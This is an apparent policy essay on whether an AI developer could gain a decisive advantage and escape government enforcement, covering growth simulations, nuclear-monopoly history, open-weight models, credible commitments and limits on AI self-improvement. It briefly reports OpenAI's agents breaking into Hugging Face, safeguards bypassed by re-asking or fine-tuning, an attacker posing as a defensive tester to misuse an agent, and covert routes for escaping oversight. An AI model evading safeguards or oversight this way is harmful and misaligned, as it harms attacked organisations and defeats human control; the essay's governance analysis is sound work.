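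Sytsma's model for RAND tests whether a temporary lead would fade or grow. It has two economies, a leader and a follower, in which AI can fully replace human labour. Part of the model describes the gap in the quality of their AI:

yearly change in the gap = initial advantage + λ × current gap + β × gap in use

If λ is negative, the follower catches up by copying. If λ is positive, better AI helps the leader improve its AI faster, which widens the gap further. The term with β covers what the leader learns by using AI more widely. In other equations, the leader can spend its extra income on more computing hardware.

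Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with randomly chosen values, giving the leader an advantage that lasted 3, 6, 12 or 24 months before fading. The leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years in 39% to 62% of runs, depending on how long that advantage lasted and how quickly investment responded. The gap tended to close in about a fifth of runs, however long the initial advantage lasted. In this model, a longer initial advantage makes an extreme gap more common, but whether the gap closes depends on feedback.

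These percentages are not probabilities, because they depend on the range of λ that Sytsma chose. He drew it evenly from −0.3 to 0.5, so about five of every eight runs assumed self-feeding AI progress. Those runs produced 96% of the hundredfold gaps. The leader got that far ahead without self-feeding progress in only 82 of the 4,000 runs, nearly always by reinvesting its income in hardware. The model also leaves out alliances and most government responses, and Sytsma stresses that a huge income gap would not by itself let the leader coerce anyone.

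The simulations are more informative about timing. In Sytsma's shorter article, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, the median time to a hundredfold gap was about ten years when AI progress was self-reinforcing, though some runs took only three. Sytsma then let the follower slow the leader's research and hardware expansion once the leader's income was five times the follower's. Even the strongest response prevented a hundredfold gap in only 12% of the self-reinforcing cases, compared with 93% of the others. Earlier action worked better, so a follower unsure whether the leader's AI progress was self-reinforcing would have reason to act before finding out.

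### Overpowering every state

Pimpale approaches the same question through weapons. Pimpale defines an actor as having a decisive strategic advantage if it could stop everyone else from developing stronger technology while continuing to develop its own, and might plausibly be willing to do so. Pimpale's series lists eight possible pathways to such an advantage, including drone swarms, biological weapons, cyberattacks, industrial capture and nanotechnology. The first it examines in detail is a nuclear first strike that would leave the victim unable to retaliate.

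Such a strike would have to destroy missile silos, mobile launchers and submarines almost simultaneously, and intercept whatever survived. AI could help by speeding up military research and making satellites and interceptors much cheaper. But the United States now has only 44 interceptors for long-range missiles, each with about a 55% chance of hitting its target. If each aimed at a different warhead, they would stop about 24. Pimpale envisions thousands more on the ground and about 100,000 in space.

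Pimpale concludes that only the United States and China could plausibly attempt this, and that it would take them two to five years after gaining a sufficient lead in AI. A company would need rockets, warheads and a military budget as well as a better model, and much might remain to be built even after AI had solved the research problems. Other pathways might need much less, so this assessment doesn't rule out a company gaining a decisive advantage.

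The one historical case of a state having the most powerful weapon to itself is the United States, which was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. The United States didn't come to dominate the world in those years. The Soviet Union tightened its control of Eastern Europe, and in 1948 it blockaded West Berlin. The Americans and their allies supplied the city by air rather than threaten to destroy Moscow.

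One reason is that the monopoly was weaker than it sounds. In mid-1948 the United States had only about 50 bombs, and the Soviet army was much larger than the Western forces in Europe. Another reason is that Americans were reluctant to use the bombs. Pimpale describes how some senior officers wanted a preventive war while the Soviet Union still couldn't strike back, but the idea got no further than a strategy exercise. Eisenhower, who became president in 1953, recoiled from the likely number of deaths and said, "You can't have this kind of war."

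Sole possession of a powerful technology therefore doesn't automatically give its owner control over other countries. *Why Strategic Superiority (Still) Doesn't Matter* (Preble and Ruiz, 2026) also rejects the claim that a larger or better nuclear arsenal lets a state compel other nuclear powers, though it deals with superiority, not monopoly.

The comparison with AI fails in several ways, most of which make AI more worrying. A bomb can only destroy or threaten, whereas a developer could use AI to make money, find legal loopholes or enter a computer system unnoticed. Leaders who would never order a massacre might be willing to do any of these. AI may also help researchers improve AI, while bombs didn't help scientists design better bombs. But the United States of 1945 already had an army, a navy and the world's largest economy, and no AI company has anything comparable.

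The most important difference is that the United States had no government above it. Nobody could make it give up the bomb, and its own proposal for international control, the Baruch Plan, failed. The US nuclear monopoly shows that a state nobody can coerce can still be far from ruling the world. An AI developer would have to escape its own government's control just to reach that position.

### Escaping one government

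Kokotajlo's review describes a disagreement with the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who agreed that a major power could pull ahead technologically and win a war easily but didn't think a corporation could. Kokotajlo replied that he was imagining a company using superior technology to take over the US government through lobbying, activism and "maybe some skullduggery", not going to war with it. He observed that small groups often gain control of much larger ones.

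A company might need a much smaller lead for this than for a war, but nobody has measured how small. The best clue is a UK AI Security Institute test in which GPT-6 Astra could take over a simulated company network that GPT-5.6 Sol, available about three months earlier, could not. However, the test had no defenders to respond. If AI progress were ten times faster, a step like that would take about nine days.

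The rest depends on which AI the government can use. If rivals are nine days behind the leading developer, the government can defend itself with AI bought from them that is almost as good as the leader's. If they are three months behind and AI is progressing at ten times the usual pace, its task is more like defending against the AI of September 2026 with the AI of March 2024, when GPT-4 was still among the best models. Even then, the government could cut off the developer's electricity if it knew about the danger and didn't need the developer's systems to keep the country running.

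Pimpale's distinction between public and covert capabilities suggests why this knowledge matters. A state can make others back down by announcing that it has a powerful weapon. A company that did so would risk having its government seize the weapon, so a secret drone swarm, for example, would be useful to a company only until the government found out. A company is therefore more likely to escape its government's control through secrecy or by becoming indispensable than by openly threatening it.

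The evidence from 2026 suggests that no developer was close to a lead large enough to escape enforcement. Rivals caught up within months, and AI's contribution to AI research was probably too weak to sustain an acceleration. Escape would probably require research to speed up sharply while the developer kept its discoveries secret and the government lacked a good alternative to the developer's systems. But a temporary speedup might be enough if the developer used it to make the government dependent on those systems.

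Officials would find it hard to see such a spurt coming. Cunningham and colleagues say the biggest unknowns are how fast algorithms are improving inside the companies, how the companies divide their research spending between people, data and computing, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. The companies could measure these and safely publish much of the data, but for now outsiders mostly have to estimate them.

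## Do open weights remove the need for an enforcer?

A government would have less to fear from confronting a leading developer if it could run its important systems on another developer's model, and open-weight models seem the obvious substitute. Advocates of open weights even hope that, with enough of these models available, society would not need to make any one company obey.

### Having an account and having a copy

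When Anthropic switched off two of its models in June 2026, businesses that had built them into their daily work were interrupted mid-task. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) note in *Sovereign by necessity?* that customers in this position usually have no remedy under their contracts. The French president warned that European governments couldn't build on models that might disappear overnight.

These customers only had access to a model, whereas someone who has downloaded the weights possesses it and no longer depends on the developer. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), users of an open model can also keep their data private, adapt the model to their own tasks and rely on it staying the same, because the provider can't alter or retire it.

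Grogan (2026) argues in *The End of the Foundation Model Era* that a government that holds a model's weights can use the model on its own terms, without worrying about the supplier's policies, finances or staff. He concludes that open models are in this sense the easiest for a state to govern, although they look like the hardest to control.

Publishing a model's weights also reduces the need for continued enforcement. Suppose a government has a 90% chance each year of holding a developer to its duty to serve customers, and that the years are independent. The chance that the duty holds for ten years running is only about 35%. If a developer publishes the weights and thousands of people copy them, somebody will almost certainly still have them ten years later without any official having to act.

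Governments have paid a lot for this kind of independence before. For years the United States deliberately degraded the civilian signal of GPS, its satellite navigation system, and after it stopped in 2000 it could still deny the service in a crisis. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that this possibility was enough to make Europe, Russia and China spend tens of billions of dollars on their own systems, even though much of Europe had been allied with the United States for decades. A state that downloads an open model gets some of the same independence for the cost of the hardware.

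The permanence that makes open weights attractive is also the main safety objection to them. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) write in *Beyond the Binary* that open-weight models come with "no undo button". The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, ban a user, repair a safeguard or withdraw the model. AISI notes that a developer who publishes the weights gives up these options for good. Nobody can then take the model away from a hospital or from a gang that attacks hospitals.

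### Who would publish the best model?

Open weights help only if somebody publishes a capable model. On 5 August 2025 OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b. Two days later it released GPT-5, but only as a service. GPT-5 scored 150 on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index and gpt-oss-120b scored 141, a gap of about seven months at the recent pace of 15 points a year. Meta has published Muse Glimmer but launched Muse Spark only through an interface. Even Alibaba, which has published many of its Qwen models, offered Qwen 3.6 Plus only through an interface in spring 2026.

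Companies that are behind have good reasons to publish their models' weights. They win users who would never have paid for a second-best service, and they make it harder for the leader to charge high prices. A company far ahead would be giving away its advantage, so the larger its lead, the less likely it is to publish its best model voluntarily. Governments might also stop their companies from publishing. Woodward and Rogoyski warn that countries treating Chinese open models as insurance against American pressure would be exposed if Beijing restricted future ones. Those countries would keep the models they had but get no newer ones.

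A law could require the developer to publish the weights, but until they are published, that law depends on an enforcer as much as an access mandate does. The developer also has more reason to resist a publication law. A developer required to sell access still has sole possession of the weights and can stop selling if the law changes. Publication can't be undone, so G, the gain from refusing, includes every future year of sole possession. Officials would also need to know that the model existed, and inspectors would need access to the company's servers to check that it hadn't published a weaker model instead.

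Once a developer publishes a model's weights, no enforcer is needed to keep that model available, but one is still needed to get the next model published. If a developer trains a new leading model every year and the state has a 90% chance of getting each one published, the chance of getting all ten over a decade is again about 35%. Models already published would stay available even if the state failed later, which an access mandate can't guarantee. But last year's model may be of little use against this year's.

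Officials might not want to order publication anyway. Few governments would make OpenAI publish GPT-6 Cyber, for example. The case for publishing a model weakens as the model becomes more dangerous, so a duty to publish would probably exempt the models that would give a developer the most power over its enforcers. Depositing copies with a few trusted institutions would be safer, but someone would have to force the developer to do this while that was still possible.

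### How far behind are the published models?

At the frontier, open models still trail closed ones. Epoch AI compared the best of each on every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026 and found that the open models were four months behind on average, or 8 points on its index. The average lag between January 2023 and October 2025 was three months. Grogan claimed in March 2026 that open models already matched commercial ones for most tasks, and this may be nearly true of routine office work.

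The four-month figure depends on a lenient test. Scores on the index are uncertain, so Epoch AI recalculated them many times from resampled data. It counted an open model as caught up with an earlier closed one if it scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. If the open model must have the higher score outright, the lag grows to six months. For instance, Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 151.6 when it was released in April 2026, ahead of GPT-5 from the previous August but behind GPT-5.2 from December, which scored 153.7.

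The gap is probably larger than the index indicates. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers tune them more to the public ones. According to *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two, though part of the difference may come from outside hosts that run the open models badly. The index also leaves out unreleased models, and a developer trying to resist an enforcer would use one of those.

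An enforcer trying to protect its own computers from a developer would care most about hacking ability. AISI tested GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Zhipu published in June 2026. On short tasks it did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February, and on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network it got about as far as Opus 4.5 from the previous November. That is a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. But AISI cautioned that open models might not match the much larger jumps that closed models made in April. An October entry in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind.

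A model that is a few months behind can also lack a particular ability entirely. In July 2026 AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested Moonshot's larger Kimi K3 on 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from websites. Woodward and Rogoyski report that Kimi K3 never ran code of its choosing on the target, the most serious outcome, while the best closed models averaged 20 out of 41. On the simulated company network, Kimi K3 finished one attempt in ten, and the strongest closed models finished six or seven in ten. The testers had turned off the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would get less out of them.

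These lags come from a period when people still did most AI research. If the leading developer's progress became ten times as fast and open models still reached each stage four months later, the gap would equal 40 months of progress at today's pace. Forty months ago, the best model on the market was GPT-4. If open developers sped up as much as the leader and copied its methods as readily as they do now, the lag would instead shrink to about 12 days.

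How much open developers could speed up depends partly on the leader. A developer can improve its model by training it on the answers of a stronger one, a method called distillation. Feng reports in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* that in September 2026 Anthropic accused several Chinese developers, including Zhipu and Moonshot, of doing this without permission. Moonshot has denied that Kimi K3's gains came from distillation. However much open developers rely on distillation, they can use it only with models they can query, so a leader that kept its best model in-house would deprive them of this help. Epoch AI measured the four-month lag while the leading companies were selling access to their models, so it could be close to a best case for open developers.

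Open developers also need chips for training. According to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*, a rule the US Commerce Department introduced in November 2026 will require suppliers to get permission to sell advanced chips to data centres that rent large amounts of advanced computing power to Chinese companies. The limit is roughly the power of 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips. Feng reports that Zhipu's next flagship model could slip to early 2027 or later. If Moonshot lost all its overseas computing power, the time between its major releases could grow from about six months to more than a year. Analysts told VOA that Huawei's chips might fill part of the gap by 2027 but that the lag would probably widen first.

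### The chips needed to run a copy

The strongest open models need a lot of hardware to run. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*. Lambda, a cloud company, says the file is about 1.56 terabytes, far more than one AI chip can hold in memory.

Moonshot recommends running Kimi K3 on clusters of 64 or more accelerators, the specialised chips that do the calculations for AI. This advice is about efficiency. Hyperstack, a cloud company, explains that the model runs more efficiently when a larger group of chips shares very fast connections. Northflank, a hosting company, notes that Moonshot has not published a minimum, and Lambda ran one copy of the model on 16 chips. vLLM is a popular program for running models, and a recipe in its *Kimi K3* (2026) uses two servers.

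At 64 chips per copy, a developer with 100,000 chips could run about 1,560 copies of a model at once, and a ministry with 640 chips could run ten. At 16 chips per copy, they could run 6,250 and 40. Either way, the developer could run about 156 times as many copies, even if both have the same weights.

How much this matters depends on the job. One copy can handle many requests at once, so ten might be enough for officials who want help reading a company's records or checking the ministry's software for flaws. But the developer could use its 1,560 copies for AI research, or use all of them to attack the ministry's network.

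Many countries would struggle to run even one copy of a model this size. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites estimates that the United States has about three-quarters of the world's AI computing capacity in large clusters and China about 15%. Only 30 countries host public cloud regions with graphics processors, the most common kind of AI chip. Gomes still thinks open models are one of the best ways for poorer countries to get independent AI, because those countries can download smaller versions that run on ordinary servers. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the frontier within a year. So the relevant lag for people without a data centre is closer to a year than to four months.

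In the 1990s the United States classed strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export, but people copied the software anyway, and by 2000 the government had largely given up. Woodward and Rogoyski see the same problem with open weights. But encryption software ran on an ordinary personal computer, while the largest open models run on chips that only a few companies can make and whose sale governments already control.

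### Cloud hosts and the dispute over Chinese models

Because the hardware is so expensive, most people use large open models through a cloud company that has downloaded the weights and sells access. Like users of closed models, they depend on a company's interface, though several companies may offer the same model.

| How someone uses a model | Who can cut them off |
|---|---|
| Closed model, through the developer's interface | The developer, or a government that can give it orders |
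| Open model, through a cloud host | The host, or a government that regulates it, but the user can look for another host |
| Open model, the user's own copy on rented chips | The company that owns the chips, but the user can keep the file |
| Open model, the user's own copy on their own chips | Someone who can seize the chips or cut off the electricity |

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it has no special power to stop people using the model, but a government might. Cloud hosts may also have their own interests. Google sells Gemini models, and both Google and Amazon own part of Anthropic, so someone trying to avoid a dominant developer could end up renting chips from one of its shareholders.

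The dependence on hosts became a political issue in 2026, because the strongest open models were mostly Chinese and many of their users were American. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, the three most used models in October on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were Chinese. Airbnb's customer-service agent uses Qwen, and the coding tool Cursor built one of its models on a version of Kimi. A US government website used an Alibaba model to help people search proposed regulations. Airbnb said it runs its few Chinese models only through approved American providers. Bresnick (2026) points out in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* that the chips and cloud services that give America its advantage also help Chinese models spread.

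Some US officials have wanted to restrict Chinese open models for more than a year. The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models* reports that the Commerce Department drafted rules against them in 2025, but advisers who favoured lighter regulation blocked the rules. The release of Kimi K3 in July 2026 and staff changes at the White House revived the idea. One option was to put Chinese AI companies on the Entity List, a trade blacklist. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs blocking US access to Chinese AI models*, American companies would then probably have needed a licence to use those companies' technology. Another option was an executive order letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed that the models were secure and accepted legal responsibility if they weren't.

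An order like that could remove Chinese models from American data centres without recalling any copies. Nobody can yet prove that a model with trillions of parameters has no hidden flaws, so a cautious host would drop it. Dean Ball, a strategist at OpenAI, predicted that officials would settle for something milder: "You just create enough regulatory risk that every regulated enterprise backs off." He thought they would avoid scaring off the largest cloud companies, because startups would then turn to less reputable hosts.

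By mid-November, officials had still not restricted Chinese models. They were discussing a rule that would make companies state on their websites which Chinese models they use, hoping that embarrassment would discourage them. The plan had no clear backing yet, but it shows that an enforcer can still pressure the users of open models, at least inside its own borders. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can work after publication, but only at the right chokepoints. For a model as large as Kimi K3, the likeliest chokepoints are chips and cloud hosts. A model that fits on a single computer has no such chokepoint.

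This should worry anyone counting on open weights for protection against a dominant developer, though it might reassure people who worry about misuse. Such a developer can't recall a rival's published model, but it can ask the government to make the model hard to use. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, argued in July that the largest closed companies wanted this kind of help against their competitors. A developer would get that help more easily if the government depended on its systems.

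### Do copies help defenders or attackers?

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. This is a small example of what advocates of open weights hope for, because OpenAI couldn't switch that model off. But it was an easier case than facing a hostile developer, since OpenAI hadn't ordered the attack and had good reason to help stop it.

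Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, says the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic of open release quoted in the same article, calls this overstated because attackers adapt faster than defenders. For example, a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, which is faster than a hospital can adapt.

Epoch AI's work on the Firefox browser supports the critic. Firefox's maintainers publish the code for a security fix before every user has received the update, so anyone who reads the fix can work out what it repairs. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had turned such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, for about $1,000 each. The attacks needed only one click from the victim. A defender with the same model could find flaws sooner, but users would still be at risk until the update reached them.

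Safeguards built into an open model are little help. AISI found that they hardly hindered its cyber tests. When DeepSeek's V4-Pro refused a task, asking again a few times was usually enough. People can also train a model to drop its safeguards. Gomes, who favours openness, cites a 2024 experiment in which researchers did this to one of OpenAI's closed models with ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20. They used a service that lets customers adapt the company's models. He concludes that keeping weights private leaves much of the problem in place.

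He also argues that if restrictions keep people from getting capable models openly, some will use foreign hosts or black-market hardware, and regulators will see even less of what they do. As evidence, he cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. This is a fair argument against clumsy restrictions, but a weaker one against keeping one very dangerous model private, since smugglers can't run a model that nobody has leaked, however many chips they have.

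Closed models don't prevent misuse either. The first publicly reported cyberattack in which AI did most of the work, in 2025, used Anthropic's closed coding agent. Woodward and Rogoyski report that a group Anthropic linked to the Chinese state told the agent it was doing defensive testing, then used it to attack about thirty organisations and got into a few. But Anthropic spotted the campaign because the agent was running on its service, and could shut the attackers out. If the group had run an open model on its own chips, no developer would have been able to notice the attack.

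Once a model's weights are openly released, no one can take the tool away from attackers, which matters most when they are anonymous or protected by a foreign government. Critics have this in mind when they say that open release arms attackers whom no one can stop, but taken literally, that claim is too strong. Police can still arrest attackers, and owners can repair their systems. Woodward and Rogoyski note that the AI-run attacks seen so far exploited familiar weaknesses, such as default passwords and outdated software.

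It also matters more where defenders can't fix the problem quickly. A software company can send out a fix within days, but vaccines against a new pathogen take months to make and distribute. Özcan and colleagues reported broad agreement that future models are highly likely to help motivated people of average expertise create threats ranging from new pathogens to automated cyberattacks. They acknowledged that nobody had yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open models, but warned against treating this as proof of safety.

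AISI treats the lag as preparation time. Companies and agencies with access to the best closed models have a few months to find and fix flaws before everyone can get open models with similar abilities and no effective safeguards. People who want open models to counterbalance a dominant developer would like the lag to be short, while a hospital trying to update its old software would like it to be long. If AI progress became ten times faster, both would be worse off, because open models might fall years behind in capability while the hospital got no more calendar time.

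Özcan and colleagues propose a compromise in which developers publish a model only when there is credible evidence that they can control its risks. This seems a sensible rule for preventing misuse, but it would keep the most dangerous models closed, and those are the ones that could put a developer beyond enforcement. Anyone who accepts the compromise therefore needs some other way to check whoever holds those models.

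### What open weights secure

Open weights are most useful to an enforcer as a fallback. Suppose a developer's AI guards a country's electricity grid, and officials have an 80% chance of detecting a breach of the rules. The sanction would cost the developer $8 billion, but ministers fear a blackout and are only 10% likely to impose it, so the expected penalty is $640 million. If an open model could take over the grid's defences, ministers might be 50% likely to act. The expected penalty would then be $3.2 billion, enough to deter a breach worth $3 billion to the developer.

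For this to work, the open model has to be good enough to protect the grid during the dispute, including from the developer if ministers think it might retaliate, but it doesn't have to match the developer's model. The government would also need the chips and engineers to run it. It would have to practise the switch beforehand, because ministers won't be more willing to confront the developer if officials have downloaded the open model but never used it.

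People who have a copy of an open-weight model and the chips to run it also keep at least that model's capability, whatever any supplier does. This minimum rises with each release. A supplier can therefore threaten them only with the loss of several months of progress, not all their AI. No single supplier controls the minimum, because several Chinese companies publish strong models, as do Meta, Nvidia and Reflection AI in the United States. If one stops publishing or goes bankrupt, the others' models are still available.

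Open weights don't ensure that others can match a developer with a decisive advantage. That developer would have a better model than anyone else's, perhaps one that outsiders had never seen, and could run many more copies of it. If AI research sped up, the open models might fall behind faster than anyone could publish new ones. In the grid example, the open model only makes ministers more willing to act. They still have to find out that the developer has turned the inspectors away and then force it to admit them.

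## Can checks be fixed in place before the advantage arrives?

In June 2026 a private letter from the Commerce Department was enough to take two of Anthropic's models off the market. Some people who worry about a runaway developer want governments to use that kind of power while they still have it. A developer that needs customers, chips and courts has to accept terms it dislikes, as the East India Company did when it needed a loan. If those terms gave outsiders some control over the strongest models, the developer might never gain a large enough lead to escape them. It would then matter much less that nobody could impose new checks on a developer with an overwhelming advantage.

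Fixing checks in place early works only if they can survive a change in the balance of power or prevent that change. A company that signs an agreement while it is weak may be able to break it without penalty once it is strong. Economists know this problem well from rulers, who have often promised to respect their subjects' property and then taken it.

### Why a promise of restraint may be worthless

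The Stuart kings of England often borrowed from rich subjects and paid them back late or not at all. In 1672 Charles II suspended payments to the bankers who had lent to the Crown. The bankers could do little about it, partly because the king could dismiss judges who displeased him. Even a king who meant to repay had trouble borrowing, because nobody could make him pay.

North and Weingast (1989) argue in *Constitutions and Commitment* that the Glorious Revolution of 1688 changed this. Parliament replaced James II with William and Mary and secured its control over taxes, and judges gained protection from dismissal. A king who defaulted could now expect Parliament to withhold money he needed the following year. As evidence, they cite the growth of government debt from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697. Lenders would probably not have lent that much if they had expected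 to lose it. But Sussman and Yafeh (2006) found that interest rates on British debt stayed high and volatile for about four decades after the revolution, so lenders may have taken longer to be convinced.

The central point of PolicyEd's *Credible Commitments*, a summary of the article, is that a rule has very different effects depending on whether the ruler can easily revise it. A royal promise to repay read much the same in 1670 and in 1700, but in 1700 the king could no longer rewrite it alone.

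Rulers and subjects often fail to strike deals that would leave both better off. The Coase theorem in economics holds that if property rights are clear and bargaining costs nothing, people will reach the most valuable outcome, whoever owns what at the start. Acemoglu (2002), in *Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?*, explains that this often fails in politics because such bargains need enforceable contracts. The state enforces most contracts, so nobody can enforce one against the people who control the state. Rulers who keep their power can't commit themselves not to use it, and if they give it up, they can't be sure of receiving what the citizens promised in return, because they no longer have the power to collect.

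A developer with an advantage over enforcers would be in a similar position to Acemoglu's rulers. It could promise to admit inspectors and later change its mind. Distrust of officials might also stop a developer from giving up control today. If officials offered it guaranteed profits and protection from seizure in exchange for a say over its models, it would have to trust them to keep the deal, and after the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic it might reasonably hesitate.

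### A bargain in two stages

Suppose that while the state is strong, a developer signs an agreement to admit inspectors and share access to its best model. Later the developer gains a large lead. Keeping the agreement is then worth $40 billion to the developer, and breaking it is worth $100 billion, so the developer will keep it only if it expects a penalty of at least $60 billion for breaking it.

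If the sanction would cost the developer 120 and detection is certain, the authorities need a 50% chance of carrying it out. They can probably manage that at the first stage. But once the developer can defeat the enforcers, the expected penalty falls to zero and the developer takes the 100. The developer could foresee this when it signed, so it had no reason to object to strict terms. Officials who also foresee it should give up very little in return for the signature.

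Now suppose that other people already hold copies of the model. The developer can still break the agreement, but it no longer gains sole possession, so breaking is worth only 50. An expected penalty of 10 is enough to deter it. With the same sanction of 120, the authorities need only about an 8% chance of carrying it out, which even a badly weakened state might achieve. If breaking were worth 35, the developer would keep the agreement without any penalty.

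Reputation could also give the developer some reason to keep the agreement. Suppose the 40 is a yearly figure and breaking the agreement gives the developer 100 once. Ignoring interest, a developer that expects to need other people for three more years does better by keeping the agreement, which earns it 120. One that expects to need nobody after two years would earn only 80, so it breaks the agreement. In Acemoglu's model, rulers who deal with citizens repeatedly can restrain themselves in this way, but not when there is too much to take, because the ruler would rather take everything at once. An agreement that holds while a model is worth a few billion dollars may therefore fail when its successor is worth far more.

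An early check is most likely to last if it changes what the developer can gain or do, because a check that only threatens punishment lasts only as long as someone can punish. Many small improvements may also achieve little. In *The Political Coase Theorem*, Galiani, Torrens and Yanguas (2014) ran an experiment on such bargains and found that only large improvements in people's ability to commit significantly raised the group's total earnings. A laboratory game differs greatly from a dispute over a frontier model, but the result is a reason to prefer a few strong checks to many weak ones.

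### Pledges, charters and laws

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards the company intends to have as its models become more capable. It used to include a pledge to pause development if the safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic dropped that pledge in a new version that took effect on 24 February 2026 (Semafor, *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*; Transformer, *The end of voluntary pauses*). Under the new version, Anthropic would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

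Outsiders noticed at once because the policy is public, but nobody could object in court and the company didn't need anyone else's consent. Under the new condition, the company is also most likely to restrain itself when it is well ahead, which is when outsiders would be least able to insist on restraint.

Anthropic later slowed down even without the pledge. In November it postponed the first stage of training its next model from that month to January, to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), dozens of technical staff have moved to safety and security work and more than 100 others are due to join them. Dropping the pledge therefore showed that the public couldn't rely on it, not that Anthropic had stopped caring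 about safety. Amodei himself has written that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", as Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. He reasoned that one company's defection would be enough to endanger the public.

A statute is harder to drop because a legislature has to repeal it, and journalists would notice the vote. But officials can stop enforcing a law without repealing it, and companies can comply only on paper. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for California's SB 53 separate from its own policy. He takes this as proof that a company will submit one document for the law and keep another "for real". He doubts that a company that wanted to game any required risk report would find it hard.

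Charters are useful because they change who makes decisions inside the company, as Parliament's control of taxes did in England. But Anthropic's founders and employees may be able to overrule its trust. People who ignored the charter could also still run the model, because a seat on the board doesn't give anyone control of the computers. Investors would probably see a formal amendment in the company's filings, but they would be much less likely to notice that managers had stopped telling the board the truth.

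### Permission to train

In June, Amodei proposed a power to block releases, which would not cover a model that its developer kept in-house. On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined legislation that would cover such models. Companies would have to assess the risks before training a new frontier model or using it internally, and the government could block its training, internal use or release.

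He also wants a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI without people. For 60 to 90 days after finishing a significantly more capable model, a company could not use it to improve future models. A government agency could lengthen the wait. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, with an exemption for safety work.

The length of the wait matters because it limits how many rounds of improvement a company could fit into a year. A 14-day wait would allow at most 26 rounds, and a 60-day wait at most six. If each round made the company's models 20% better by some measure, 26 rounds would improve them about 114-fold and six rounds about threefold. Today the difference would be far smaller, because real rounds also involve months of training and experiments. The wait would matter most if AI had made the rest of each round very quick.

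A speed limit on AI self-improvement offers the best argument for acting early. It is still a rule with a penalty, so a developer beyond the law's reach could ignore it. But while companies obey it, none of them can use rapid self-improvement to get beyond the law's reach. The state has to enforce the limit only at the start, when the state is strong, and each year that companies comply helps it stay strong.

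The main weakness of a limit on using new models to write training code is that a company could break it in secret. It could start using a model this way a week after finishing it, and outsiders would see nothing unusual. Engineers or embedded evaluators might notice, if the company still gave them access to the relevant systems. A few months of undetected violations might be enough to start the acceleration the limit was meant to prevent.

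Officials could also undo the limit themselves by granting exemptions or working too slowly. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a framework in which the Center for AI Standards and Innovation has to evaluate models before release but can't block them. Developers could release a model if the centre missed its deadline, so evaluation before release would be guaranteed only when the centre had enough staff to keep up.

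The grounds for blocking a model matter too. A draft proposal by Anthropic, which Politico obtained in October, would block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). A model that made a company indispensable to the government might meet neither threshold. Amodei's November outline goes further by letting an agency set capability limits and block models that exceeded them without adequate safeguards. But the safeguards he has in mind mostly concern dangerous models, and a safe model could still give its owner too much power.

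Congress may not act in time. In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a draft that would give the government this power. Democrats won both houses in November, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). But Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs, told Stanton that the Trump administration would veto anything they passed. An override takes two-thirds of each house, or 290 and 67 votes if everyone votes, so Democrats would need dozens of Republicans.

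A national speed limit would also leave Chinese developers free to continue. American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of them, by Amodei's estimate in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Two 90-day waits would use up about six months of that lead if all progress stopped, but people could keep working with older models. Amodei also wants to slow China through tighter controls on chips and remote computing. Even so, the risk of losing the lead means that a lasting speed limit probably needs other countries to join.

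### Evaluators inside, copies outside

Amodei would require every frontier company to give embedded evaluators roughly the access its employees have. He compares this with bank supervision. The largest American banks have government examiners working inside them who can ask for records without waiting for a yearly visit.

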